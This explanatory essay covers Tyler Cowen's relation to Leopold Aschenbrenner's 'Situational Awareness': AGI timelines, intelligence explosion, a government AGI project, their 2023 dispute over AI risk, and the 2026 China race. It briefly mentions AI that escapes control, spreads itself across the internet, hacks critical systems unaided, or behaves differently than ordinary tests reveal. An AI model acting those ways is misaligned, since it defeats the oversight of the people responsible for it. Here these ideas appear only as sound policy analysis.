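# Tyler Cowen's response to Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"

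## Aschenbrenner's essay and Cowen's post of June 2024

*Situational Awareness* (2024) is a 165-page essay on the future of artificial intelligence by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner predicted that AI systems would match expert AI researchers by about 2027, that far more capable systems could follow within a year or so, and that the US government would end up in charge of AI development. He put the essay online on 4 June 2024. The economist Tyler Cowen linked to it the same day in *Leopold Aschenbrenner on AGI, and security matters* (2024), a short post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he writes with Alex Tabarrok. Cowen gave no opinion of the essay there, so his view of its claims has to be inferred from what he said about the same questions in a 2023 dispute with Aschenbrenner, in interviews about AI and growth, and in 2026 columns on the AI arms race.

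### Cowen and Aschenbrenner before 2024

Cowen teaches at George Mason University in Virginia. He started Emergent Ventures at the university's Mercatus Center. It gives grants and fellowships to people with ambitious ideas for improving society, according to the website *Emergent Ventures Winners*. The list of winners for September 2026, Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures winners, 59th cohort* (2026), has three people aged 15 or 16 with projects involving AI.

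Aschenbrenner was 17 when he won his grant, and Cowen called him an "economics prodigy", according to Fortune (2025). He had entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated as valedictorian at 19. He then worked for the FTX Future Fund, a charity founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, until Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed in November 2022. In 2023 he joined OpenAI's new Superalignment team. Alignment means making AI systems reliably do what their developers or users intend. The usual method relies on people rating a model's answers, and the team worked on the problem that this method may fail once a model is too advanced for raters to tell a good answer from a bad one.

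OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, saying he had leaked internal information. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a brainstorming document on safety and security with three outside researchers, which he described as normal practice. He believed the real cause was an earlier memo in which he had called the company's defences against foreign theft "egregiously insufficient". OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to the firing. Aschenbrenner therefore had both inside knowledge and a grievance when he wrote the essay's chapter on laboratory security.

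### Counting the orders of magnitude

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. Aschenbrenner uses a narrower test: whether a system can do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. In the essay's first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he extrapolates from trends to argue that this will happen by 2027.

The quantity he extrapolates is effective compute: the computing power that goes into training a model, multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result from a tenth of the computing power, effective compute has risen tenfold even though nobody has bought a chip. Aschenbrenner counts in orders of magnitude (OOMs), each of which is a factor of ten. Half an OOM is therefore a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Drawing on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, he puts the trend in computing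 power at about 0.5 OOM a year and the trend in algorithms at about another 0.5. Over the four years after GPT-4, the model that OpenAI released in 2023, that gives

(0.5 + 0.5) × 4 = 4 OOMs, and 10⁴ = 10,000.

Aschenbrenner's own main estimate is ten times larger, at about 5 orders of magnitude, or 100,000-fold, with a range of 3 to 6. Most of the difference comes from computing power. He thinks computing power will very likely grow by another 2 orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, and that 3 is plausible because a training cluster costing $100 billion or more was rumoured.

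| OOMs of effective compute | GPT-2 to GPT-4, 2019–2023 | Trend rates over four years | Aschenbrenner's forecast to end of 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power | about 3.5–4 | 2 | 2–3 |
| Algorithms | 1–2 | 2 | 1–3 |
| Total | 4.5–6 | 4 | 3–6, best guess about 5 |

Aschenbrenner argues that people should expect a second jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he compares to the distance between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. That jump took 4.5 to 6 OOMs. The two trend rates give only 4, so his argument needs the extra OOM from the forecast of exceptional spending to reach that range. He writes that the conclusion requires nothing more than "believing in straight lines on a graph", but it also requires believing that computing power will grow faster than its trend for a few years.

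Aschenbrenner adds to effective compute what he calls unhobbling, which means changes that let a model use abilities it already has. One example is letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers, which he estimates is equivalent to a more than tenfold gain in effective compute on mathematics problems. Other examples are giving it tools or a longer memory for the task in hand. His best evidence is a set of tasks from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The same underlying GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of those tasks as a raw model, 20% in the version OpenAI released, and nearly 40% with tools, supporting software and better training after release. Aschenbrenner admits that these gains are hard to convert into OOMs, so he leaves them out of his total. They still matter a good deal to his forecast, because he expects them to turn a chatbot into something like a remote colleague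 who can work alone for weeks.

Effective compute measures what goes into a model, so the sum doesn't show how capable a model with 10,000 times as much would be. Predicting whether it could do a job also requires knowing how skill increases with OOMs. Suppose that doing an AI researcher's work takes *x* OOMs beyond GPT-4. At one OOM a year, AGI arrives in 2026 if *x* is 3 and in 2031 if *x* is 8. Two people can agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about *x*. Aschenbrenner has good evidence that models improve steadily with scale on many tests. He has much less evidence about which test score corresponds to doing the job, and his comparison with schoolchildren is, as he says, highly imperfect.

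Progress might also slow because the supply of text for training is running down. Meta's Llama 3 model was trained on over 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while a large public scrape of the internet contains about 30 trillion, not counting duplicates. Repeating the same text helps for a while, but Aschenbrenner cites research in which the benefit had almost vanished after sixteen passes. He expects the laboratories to get past this "data wall" with model-generated text and training by trial and error. But he concedes "a very real chance things stall out", in which case AI might matter about as much as the internet did.

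Aschenbrenner gives a better reply to the problem of *x* in an addendum to the chapter. He argues that since nobody knows how many OOMs AGI needs, people should spread their uncertainty over OOMs rather than calendar years. He estimates that the world will pass through more than ten OOMs this decade and then slow down sharply, because spending can't keep multiplying once a cluster costs a noticeable share of national income. A large part of the probability therefore falls before the early 2030s. Any forecast about spending and algorithms is open to doubt, but this argument is stronger than the schoolchild comparison. It supports a high chance of AGI within the decade, which is a weaker claim than AGI by 2027. That August, Kannegieter (2024) criticized the 2027 date in *AI Timelines and National Security*, arguing that the assumptions behind it needed more scrutiny.

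### From AGI to The Project

Aschenbrenner expects an intelligence explosion once AI can do AI research, with very fast progress as AI systems improve AI systems. In the second chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he estimates that the chips available by 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, compared with the few hundred at a leading laboratory at the time. Algorithms had been improving by 0.5 OOM a year, a rate that gives 5 OOMs in ten years. He thinks the automated researchers could make the same progress in a year or less. The result would be superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive work.

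Aschenbrenner expects roughly a million times more research effort to speed up progress only tenfold. He sets the speed-up so much lower to allow for bottlenecks, the scarce inputs that limit output however plentiful everything else becomes. Experiments need chips, and 100 million automated researchers would have no more chips for experiments than the humans they replaced. Aschenbrenner regards this as the most important objection. He answers that automated researchers could run more small tests, make fewer mistakes and judge better which experiments are worth running. His friend James Bradbury asked why the tens of thousands of academics already working on machine learning add so little to progress at the leading laboratories. Aschenbrenner calls this perhaps the most compelling form of the counterargument he has heard. He also allows that the last tenth of a researcher's job may resist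 automation, but thinks this would cause a delay of only a couple of years.

Aschenbrenner then turns to military power, using the Gulf War of 1991 as his model. In that war, a coalition with technology some 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed a large Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground campaign. He reasons that if superintelligence packs decades of military research into a few years, a country one to three years ahead would have a comparable advantage, and that a lead of months might be enough if the intelligence explosion is fast enough. Aschenbrenner thinks China could compete by building more and by stealing technology. In a decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and electricity may limit the largest training clusters more than chips do.

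In the chapter on laboratory security in *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues for protecting model weights (the file of numbers that makes up a finished model) and the algorithmic secrets behind them from theft. He says that stealing GPT-4's weights would not help China much, but that a thief who stole the weights of an automated AI researcher could start an intelligence explosion at once. He considers protecting algorithmic secrets more urgent because the laboratories were already working out the methods that AGI would need. He estimates that these secrets are worth at least a tenfold increase in computing power, and that the important ones would leak within 12 to 24 months.

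Aschenbrenner expects a government-led AGI programme, which he calls *The Project*, to be under way by 2027 or 2028, partly because he doubts that private companies can hold off a determined intelligence service. He presents the programme mainly as a prediction, though he also argues that the alternatives are worse.

Some of these claims depend on others. The intelligence explosion he describes requires AI that can do AI research. Without the explosion, a lead of a few months is worth much less, because rivals have time to catch up. The Project requires officials to believe in both the speed and the military stakes. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, adds that it requires AI that stays controllable. The case for better security depends less on the other claims. Trade secrets worth a tenfold increase in computing power deserve protection even if superintelligence is decades away. Only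 the extreme measures, such as sealed data centres with military guards, depend on AGI being close.

A chain of claims like this is less likely to hold than any single claim in it. Suppose a reader gives each of four claims an 80% chance, provided the ones before it hold: AGI by about 2027, a fast intelligence explosion, a decisive military advantage and a government takeover. That reader should give the whole story about a 41% chance. One can therefore be impressed by Aschenbrenner's trend lines and still expect no Project, or accept his worries about theft while rejecting his dates.

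### What Cowen posted

Cowen's post on Marginal Revolution opens with links to a PDF of the essay, the web version, and a preview of the table of contents on Twitter. It also links to Aschenbrenner's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Cowen says he hasn't heard the interview but that a friend sent him an excerpt, which takes up the rest of the post.

The passage comes about two hours and twenty minutes into the conversation and isn't about AGI. In it, Aschenbrenner explains why he didn't become an academic economist. He recalls that Cowen took him aside, told him he was "one of the top young economists I've ever met", and said he should probably not go to graduate school. Aschenbrenner thought this was good advice. He adds that Cowen introduced him to the "Twitter weirdos", or at least to the broader culture around them, and that he came away feeling he had to move west again. Patel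 is amused that a 60-year-old economist introduced Aschenbrenner to Twitter.

The recollection is Aschenbrenner's, but Cowen reprinted it without correcting it, and it fits the Emergent Ventures grant. So the post is decent evidence that Cowen thought highly of Aschenbrenner and was happy for readers to know of the connection. It offers very little evidence of what he thought of the essay, because he neither endorses nor disputes any of its claims. His disclaimer covers only the interview, and he doesn't say whether he had read the 165-page essay, which had come out that day. The title, "Security matters", most naturally means "matters of security", a label for part of the essay's contents. Nothing in the post supports reading it as a sentence in which Cowen agrees that security is important.

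Cowen does not seem to have followed up with a review or column about the essay during the rest of 2024. He writes and talks a great deal, so he may well have made a passing remark in an interview or on social media. It would be a mistake to treat the post's friendly tone as agreement, since the two had argued over AI risk only the year before.

### Aaronson's fuller reaction

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, did take a position that month, in a blog post also titled *Situational Awareness*. He had got to know Aschenbrenner on the Superalignment team and, like Cowen, he liked him, so neither man was a detached judge. Aaronson called the essay "one of the most extraordinary documents I've ever read". He thought Aschenbrenner had shown that people were still treating AI as a business story, like the personal computer, when it was also a national security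 story on the scale of nuclear weapons or beyond. He could hardly imagine a US security official reading the essay without alarm. He was more careful about the forecasts, and wrote that he didn't know how they would look from 2030.

In the comments under the post, Seth Finkelstein compared the essay to the old promise that nuclear power would make electricity too cheap to meter, a wrong prediction based on sound physics. Aaronson thought the nuclear example supported the opposite view, since nuclear weapons did transform world politics. Another reader objected that racing China makes no sense while nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. Aaronson agreed that Aschenbrenner had "only pretty weak rebuttals" to this. He cared about the scenario anyway, because he thought AI that helps bad people do terrible things might arrive decades before AI that decides to do them by itself. James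 Cross asked how anyone could know that the cost of each further step in intelligence doesn't rise exponentially, which is the problem of *x* again. Aaronson answered that "we genuinely don't know", and that Aschenbrenner had acknowledged this. But after the surprise of recent language models, he thought the burden of proof lay with people who saw no appreciable chance of danger soon.

Aaronson took positions on the trend lines, alignment and the military stakes, with different degrees of confidence in each, while Cowen gave his readers the links and a story about graduate school. By October 2025 Aaronson's worry had shifted towards the essay's audience. He told Fortune that people in Washington who wanted to speed up AI at all costs to beat China would use the essay, even if Aschenbrenner did not share that view.

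## The 2023 dispute over AI risk and China

In the spring of 2023, fourteen months before "Situational Awareness", Cowen and Aschenbrenner disagreed about existential risk from AI, the risk that it causes human extinction or a disaster on that scale. They debated it in person at an Emergent Ventures conference. Aschenbrenner then wrote a reply to Cowen's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), posted on Marginal Revolution on 27 March. This exchange seems to be their only direct argument in writing.

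### Cowen's case for taking the plunge

Cowen started from the claim that nearly all living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", with America dominant over much of the world and no truly radical technological change. He thought AI was about to bring such change, and that Ukraine and Taiwan were straining American dominance.

He then argued that nobody can foresee where a radical technology leads, and that people at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had no real idea of what would follow. He thought short-term forecasts were possible, if imperfect, but medium-term and long-term ones were not. He therefore called for "radical agnosticism" about predictions of AI catastrophe, which meant treating every specific scenario as pretty unlikely. He also distrusted the way people arrive at such predictions. He argued that destruction is easier to describe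 than the many ways a society holds together, so anyone who reasons about the future from a blank slate will drift towards pessimism. He made fun of nine-part arguments built on old concepts from LessWrong, a web forum where much of the thinking about AI risk developed, and preferred to reason from history. The printing press helped to bring about both the scientific revolution and the Wars of Religion, and he thought anyone replaying history would still choose to have it.

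An obvious objection is that radical uncertainty about AI is a reason not to proceed, just as nobody should board a plane without knowing whether it can land. Cowen answered that the old stability was ending whatever happened with AI, so avoiding upheaval was not an option. The remaining question was whether Americans would get something in return. He thought AI offered cheap intelligence, help against other existential risks and perhaps a longer period of American dominance. Waiting might only produce a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, and he saw no prospect of international cooperation, so he concluded that "we should take the plunge". He still supported work on alignment and had funded some of it through Emergent Ventures.

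Cowen's own forecasts weaken his position. He expected the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, and he thought leadership in AI might prolong American power. Both are medium-term predictions about a radical technology. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made a version of this objection in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to infer "it'll be fine" from "we can't predict anything about it". Alexander, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, tried to find a better argument in Cowen's post. One candidate was a base rate. There have been perhaps a hundred major inventions since farming began, and none of them killed everyone. But one could just as well count the dozen or so times that a more intelligent human species succeeded an earlier one, and by Alexander's rough estimate the earlier species died out every time. Cowen had not given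 an argument for preferring one count to the other.

Alexander had just criticized people who divide the possibilities into a hundred and get 1%, but his own rule for total uncertainty is no better. He would assign 50% to a statement he knew nothing about, a figure that comes from dividing the possibilities into two. He showed that agnosticism is no reason for calm, but he didn't show what probability it supports.

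### The column against a pause

Two days after Cowen's post, Elon Musk, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and many others called for a six-month halt to developing next-generation models, as Meyer (2023) reported in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*. Cowen answered on 3 April in a Bloomberg column, *By Pausing AI, We’d Only Be Hurting Ourselves* (2023). He argued that a slowdown would accomplish very little, and that it would politicize AI development, damage US national security and perhaps drive talent out of some of the country's most innovative companies. He expected even a voluntary pause to attract regulators and Congress. He asked what proof would be enough to let work resume, and feared that politicians would extend the delay indefinitely.

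Cowen already had a security argument against slowing down more than a year before "Situational Awareness", though it was more modest than Aschenbrenner's. He worried about losing a lead, and he had long expected AI to have military uses. In another column, *What If Our Technology Turns Against Us?*, he called it a general principle of history that new technologies end up as weapons or instruments of war, and gave the horse and the railroad as examples. But a country can fall behind in railroads without losing everything, and neither the March post nor the column depends on the idea that whoever gets AGI first will dominate the world.

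Cowen did not change his mind about the pause. On 23 May 2024, twelve days before Aschenbrenner's essay came out, he wrote in *The death of the AI safety movement?* that the petition "was a bad idea, and got nowhere".

### Aschenbrenner's reply

Aschenbrenner published his *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* on 6 April 2023. According to Aschenbrenner, Cowen had complained that replies by Alexander and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz neither reasoned historically nor dealt with China, and Aschenbrenner set out to do both.

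Aschenbrenner began with covid, when one loud camp wanted lockdown forever and another wanted to "let 'er rip". He argued that the productive answer was to speed up vaccines and use masks in the meantime. He thought the AI debate had split in the same way, and placed Cowen nearer the second camp. That was a little unfair, since Cowen had funded alignment research, though he had proposed nothing on the scale Aschenbrenner had in mind.

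Aschenbrenner's central claim in the reply was that AGI would be "the most powerful weapon man has ever created". He asked readers to imagine 100 million of the world's smartest researchers helping to build a bioweapon, and summed up the threat as "nukes, but 10x". He concluded that the United States must stay ahead of China, because whoever dominates AI may be able to dominate the world, and must also be able to control what it builds. He supported US controls on exports of AI chips, and thought the American lead was healthy but could disappear quickly. He also thought nobody had a convincing technical plan for controlling systems more capable than people.

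For the second point, Aschenbrenner used the false alarms of the early Cold War, including stray geese that nearly set off a nuclear warning system. Cowen had used almost the same example a year earlier in *Are nuclear weapons or Rogue AI the more dangerous risk?* (2022), where he asked how many public intellectuals campaign to make sure that nuclear powers can tell a rocket from a flock of birds. Cowen was arguing that nuclear war was by far the larger danger, while Aschenbrenner was arguing that AGI would need the same care. Aschenbrenner's argument has the advantage of not needing a long-range forecast, since one can want reliable launch controls without predicting an accidental launch.

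The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weaker because, as Cowen said in 2022, they are known to work and are destructive whether or not anyone "aligns" them. In 2023 nobody had built an AGI, and its value as a weapon was a guess. Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation warned in *Today's AI Threat* that equating AI with nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the arms race's worst moments. Aschenbrenner's two conclusions can also conflict, because a country racing a close rival has less time to make its systems controllable. He replied that an American laboratory without a good answer on safety would face so much public resistance that it would be slower anyway. This is plausible if society has time to object, but it helps less if China is a few months behind.

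Aschenbrenner made two proposals:

- **A crash programme on alignment.** He wanted billion-dollar projects staffed by the best machine-learning researchers, on the model of Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated covid vaccines. He said this could be "a large-scale private effort".
- **Independent testing.** The laboratories would let outside auditors such as ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, examine powerful models before release. If a model could cause catastrophic damage, for instance by helping to build bioweapons or by spreading on its own across the internet, the laboratory would not release it until it passed safety checks. Otherwise the laboratory would be free to go ahead.

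The second proposal partly meets Cowen's worry about what proof could end a pause, because it ties any delay to a particular model and a particular test. Both men opposed the pause itself. Aschenbrenner thought that laboratories would spend the six months preparing a bigger training run, and that too little good alignment research was under way to benefit from the time. He also feared crying wolf over models that were not yet dangerous. He compared a general halt to disarmament during rapid technological change, when one cheat with a crash programme can overtake everyone. The arms reductions of the 1980s were safer because each side kept thousands of warheads. He was open to a later pause, after something like an AI version of 9/11.

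In a footnote, Aschenbrenner put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at about 5% over the next 20 years. With 8 billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, so the figure is alarming even though survival would be very likely. Cowen gave no number, but his "distant possibility" could mean 5%, and Aschenbrenner agreed with him that no specific scenario deserved much weight. They may have disagreed less about the size of the risk than about how much work it justified.

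### Forecasting progress and forecasting catastrophe

Aschenbrenner's sharpest criticism was of Cowen's record. He wrote that when Holden Karnofsky was saying a year earlier that AGI could come soon, Cowen had answered that such forecasts made his head hurt and that nobody could predict such a thing. Aschenbrenner wrote that "Tyler was wrong" and was now taking the same agnostic position on catastrophe.

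Cowen's record is better than that suggests. The headache remark comes from his February 2022 post on nuclear weapons, a response to a long piece by Alexander on rogue AI. He said he took no particular form of technological progress for granted "along any time frame". He was declining to forecast, so he wasn't wrong in the way he would have been had he predicted slow progress. That June, a survey of bloggers, *Why so little AI risk on rationalist-adjacent blogs?*, listed him as "explicitly ambivalent". He had also published Karnofsky's case at length in *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022) and given him the last word. Karnofsky saw no way to put the chance of transformative AI this century much below one in three. GPT-4 made that estimate look more plausible, but a forecast about a whole century was still far from settled in 2023.

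Still, refusing to forecast had a drawback, because people who were willing to forecast saw the advance in AI coming sooner. Karnofsky had warned that it could be very bad news if people like Cowen treated transformative AI as remote until it was obvious. A year later, Cowen was calling AI a "truly major, transformational" advance.

Aschenbrenner's best witnesses were the main builders of GPT-3, who also wrote the best-known paper on how models improve with scale. They had left OpenAI to found Anthropic because they thought OpenAI was doing too little about safety. The strongest reason to trust them is that their claim, that no one knew how to control a superhuman system, was about the current state of engineering. A commenter on Mowshowitz's *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI* pointed out that an engineer can tell that a reactor design might melt down without knowing the long-term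 effects of nuclear power. And if AGI was only a few years away, some of the danger would fall within the short term, for which Cowen allowed forecasts.

Cowen's best answer came in a column that May, *Second-guess AI 'experts'* (2023), which doesn't mention Aschenbrenner. He argued that building AI doesn't make people experts on its wider effects. Predicting those effects would require modeling the ways many AI systems check and balance one another, much as human institutions do, and he doubted that anyone could do this yet. He also noted that few national security specialists had resigned to warn about AI, although they study how destructive acts spread through a society. This point is weak because most of them had probably not thought much about AGI by early 2023.

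The founders of leading AI laboratories are also a selected group, prominent partly because their bet on scale paid off, and Cowen had warned in 2022 against judging past forecasters by those who became famous for being right. Forecasts of extinction also can't be scored the way forecasts of capabilities can, by checking them against each new model. *0. Introduction*, an essay that defends Cowen's method, quotes Anthropic itself as finding even the near-term behaviour of AI systems very difficult to predict, and the safety of future systems harder still.

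It helps to split the forecast of catastrophe into parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(AGI) × P(control fails, given AGI) × P(catastrophe, given that control fails).

If AGI is certain within 20 years, a 20% chance that control fails and a 25% chance that such a failure is catastrophic give Aschenbrenner's 5% (0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05). If only one failure in fifty would be catastrophic, the risk falls to 0.4%. A good record on AI progress is evidence about when AGI will arrive, and experience building the systems is evidence about whether control will fail. Neither is much evidence about whether a failure would be catastrophic, which depends on governments, rival AI systems and how quickly people notice trouble. So Aschenbrenner was right that the builders deserved a hearing on whether they could control AGI, but their record lends much less support to any estimate of the chance of extinction.

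Cowen had no evidence for a low third term either, and in the May column he admitted that the debate was "largely about priors". He wanted the other side to produce a model. According to New Savanna's *Can we make sense of AI Doom?* (2023), he subtitled his 4 April post on whether natural selection favours AI "Model this!". That month he also published a reply from Richard Ngo of OpenAI on Marginal Revolution (2023). Ngo conceded that alignment researchers had not tried hard enough to set out their arguments in formal papers, and said he knew of only one peer-reviewed paper making the case for AI risk. But he doubted that a formal model would shed much light. Aschenbrenner did not offer a formal model or show how he derived his 5%.

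### From private effort to a state project

The 2023 reply already contains much of "Situational Awareness", including the 100 million researchers, the race with China, the unsolved problem of control and the worry about espionage. Aschenbrenner predicted that model weights would become a target "the same way nuclear secrets are" and wanted auditors to check the laboratories' security.

Aschenbrenner's view of the government's role changed between 2023 and 2024. In 2023 he told readers that they need not rely on "dysfunctional government" for the alignment programme, and warned that "Lina Khan-types" would write any regulations, referring to the then head of the Federal Trade Commission. He allowed in a footnote that officials might one day adopt the industry's own procedures, perhaps after frightening demonstrations and a laboratory's refusal to cooperate. That would have meant rules for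 private companies, whereas by 2024 he expected the government to run the AGI programme.

Aschenbrenner's later view arguably fits his premises better, because no government leaves its most powerful weapon to private firms for which outside testing is voluntary. In 2023 he already described AI as a weapon and warned about spies, but he did not conclude that the government would take it out of private hands. His quarrel with OpenAI over security may have helped change his mind.

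Cowen stayed wary of state power. In May 2023 he said on EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that people worried about AI were too willing to empower the government. This criticism hardly applied to Aschenbrenner at the time. By March 2026 Cowen was arguing that nationalization would make America lose the AI race, according to the summary in TBPN Digest's *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (2026).

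## Whether the government should take over AGI development

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner explains why he changed his mind about the state's role in AGI. He says he is a big believer in the American private sector, and that he thought about AGI the same way "until I joined an AI lab". He found that the labs were good at turning research into products. But he thought they were still start-ups, and that leaving superintelligence to them would be like letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

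### The case for The Project

Aschenbrenner favors government control partly because a chief executive in sole command of superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the US government, if the technology is as powerful a weapon as he expects. The executive wouldn't need loyal staff, because AI would already have replaced most of them. Aschenbrenner would rather rely on the constitution, the courts and generals who refuse illegal orders, which have checked the government's power for centuries. He writes that the laboratories' special governance structures collapsed at the first test. He presumably means OpenAI's board, which fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and had to take him back within days.

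Aschenbrenner thinks the threat of Chinese espionage alone would require a government project, because adequate security would mean extreme vetting, constant monitoring and work inside secure government facilities. He thinks the discovery of Chinese spies in the laboratories is a likely trigger for such a project.

Besides its military value, a lead over China would allow more time for safety. If alignment tests gave ambiguous results, a country that was clearly ahead could delay its next training run by three months. Competing companies would find this hard, because any of them could rush ahead while the others waited. Aschenbrenner doubts that regulation could keep up with a situation that changes every week.

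Aschenbrenner expects officials to change their minds suddenly, as they did in the spring of 2020, when Congress went within weeks from ignoring covid to appropriating more than 10% of GDP. He predicts a frightening demonstration, such as a model that hacks critical systems by itself, and a sombre mood in Washington around 2026 or 2027, shortly before The Project begins. He also expects the government to be late and clumsy. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb in 1939, but the full-scale programme began only in December 1941. Slow progress in Washington is therefore weak evidence against the forecast until the deadline is close.

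Aschenbrenner thinks the government is more likely to form a joint venture with the laboratories and the big cloud companies than to have the military employ the researchers. The venture might work through defence contracts like those of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay trillions of dollars for chips and power. Private firms make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one, so he calls his version "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of that class. He expects companies to sell civilian applications later, just as Boeing built bombers before it built the 707 airliner. The arrangement still counts as nationalization if the term includes effective control as well as ownership, because the state would decide what the companies build and who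 may work on it.

Aschenbrenner says his main claim about The Project, his name for a government-led AGI effort, "is not normative, but descriptive". But he also calls it "the only sane one" among the options, and wants it to start a couple of years before the intelligence explosion. His recommendation depends on officials running the programme well, and he is much less sure of that than of his forecast that they will step in when AI begins to look like a weapon. A reader could therefore accept the forecast and take it as a warning.

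### Cowen's column of March 2026

The Free Press published Cowen's column *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* on 15 March 2026. According to TBPN Digest, an automated summary, Cowen thinks the military race is real. He says AI can help with cyberattacks, surveillance, bioweapon design and perhaps the disruption of missile defences. But he thinks such races are a normal part of modern history, and that space weapons, hypersonic missiles and lasers would have posed comparable threats even without AI. He wants the United States to keep its lead.

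Cowen opposes nationalization on practical grounds. Top-down control worked for the atomic bomb, but private companies built the strongest AI models, even in China, where the state has a much larger role in the economy. Top researchers earn tens of millions of dollars, and governments have a poor record with advanced software. Cowen expects bureaucratic procurement to destroy the companies that drive progress and let competitors take the lead.

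The comparison with China is Cowen's best evidence, since the Chinese government would face fewer obstacles if it wanted to build AI itself. But the evidence comes from a period when AI was mainly a commercial product, and Aschenbrenner agrees that start-ups are good at building those. He predicts a government takeover at about the time AI systems begin to do most of the research. If they do, the salaries and morale of human researchers will matter much less than in 2026.

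The point about pay is also stronger against a government laboratory than against a joint venture, because contractors don't have to follow government pay scales. Cowen has a partial answer, since he had earlier likened the large defence contractors to state-owned enterprises. Jon Finer reminded him of this in *AI With a Western Soul (with Tyler Cowen)* (February 2026), an episode of The Long Game, the podcast Finer hosts with Jake Sullivan. Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser, and Finer was his deputy. Cowen replied that newer military suppliers such as Palantir and Anduril had made him less pessimistic, but he worried that the Trump administration was demanding political loyalty from contractors and cited Anthropic as the current example.

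It isn't clear whether Cowen names Aschenbrenner in the March column. TBPN Digest mentions the forecast of a government-led project as context, but the software, not Cowen, may have added that. The closing passage, which Cowen reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race*, doesn't mention Aschenbrenner. The column argues against The Project, but it may not be a deliberate reply to Aschenbrenner.

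Cowen ends his response by saying he thinks the biggest risk is that the government with the most powerful AI "becomes the bad guy itself". He cites the Vietnam War as the least controversial evidence that America is not always a force for good, and fears the country might become worse if it could act without constraint. He therefore wants faster technology, capitalism and careful military procurement, along with some of the suspicion that the New Left and anti-war libertarians felt towards the US government in the 1960s and 1970s. He admits that these ideas are not entirely consistent.

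Both men fear unchecked power, but Aschenbrenner worries more about company chief executives and Cowen more about the state. Vietnam is a good counterexample to Aschenbrenner's trust in American institutions, because the war went on for years despite Congress, the courts and a free press. Keeping the companies private doesn't remove the danger Cowen fears, since the government can buy their models, so private ownership helps only if a company can refuse. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the Department of Defense designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

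### How much a lead over China is worth

In the February conversation, Sullivan said much of the talk about a race rests on the theory that whoever first reaches some threshold of capability gets an intelligence explosion, and with it a decisive strategic advantage. He was sceptical of it. Cowen rejected the idea that reaching the threshold would set off an intelligence explosion, because he saw progress as "always a bit of a messy slog" and didn't expect AI to improve itself at great speed without people to steer and apply it.

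He then argued that even a large lead would achieve little. The atomic bomb gave America a big advantage over the Soviet Union for only a few years. In the 1950s the government had plans to attack China with nuclear weapons but never carried them out. For two or three years, an AI lead might make the United States feel sure it could defend Taiwan, but then China would catch up, and both countries would be back where they started, with more destructive weapons. Sullivan raised the objection that the leader could use cyberattacks to sabotage rivals' AI. "Good luck with that", Cowen said. He thought China could disconnect some of its work from global networks.

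Cowen's history is fairly convincing about American restraint but much less informative about what China would do with a lead, and Aschenbrenner wants to deny China the lead as much as he wants America to have it. Cowen himself said that China wants the United States out of most of Asia, and that a Chinese edge in AI would make him "extremely uncomfortable". The atomic bomb was also a single invention that a rival could copy, whereas Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to keep producing new weapons, so the country behind would have to keep catching up. The argument about new weapons depends on the intelligence explosion, which Cowen doesn't expect.

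Cowen thus values American leadership but does not think it would be decisive. He supported limits on selling advanced chips to China. He expects them to matter less each year but would keep them because "limited gains are better than no gains". He thinks it most likely that China will stay about a year behind on models, have more energy and keep learning from American systems. He gave a 10% chance that the Communist Party would reject AI as too subversive.

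He also described a form of Western influence that doesn't depend on staying ahead. Most good training text comes from the West, so he thinks even Chinese models reason like a kind, centre-left American polymath. He called this arguably "the biggest soft power win in all of human history". On this view, a Chinese company that copies an American model also spreads American ideas. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) was more concerned in a joint report of 20 November, which found that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary tests may miss. A model that reasons like a Westerner could also still help the Chinese military plan a blockade.

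There is little doubt that Chinese companies have copied American models. Stan (2026) reports in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that in September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, for copying leading American models on an industrial scale since late 2024. The companies used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Aschenbrenner was right that Chinese developers would try to obtain the American laboratories' technology. But his remedy was to secure the model weights, and even a sealed data centre does not prevent distillation as long as customers can query the model.

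### Whether the forecast feeds the race

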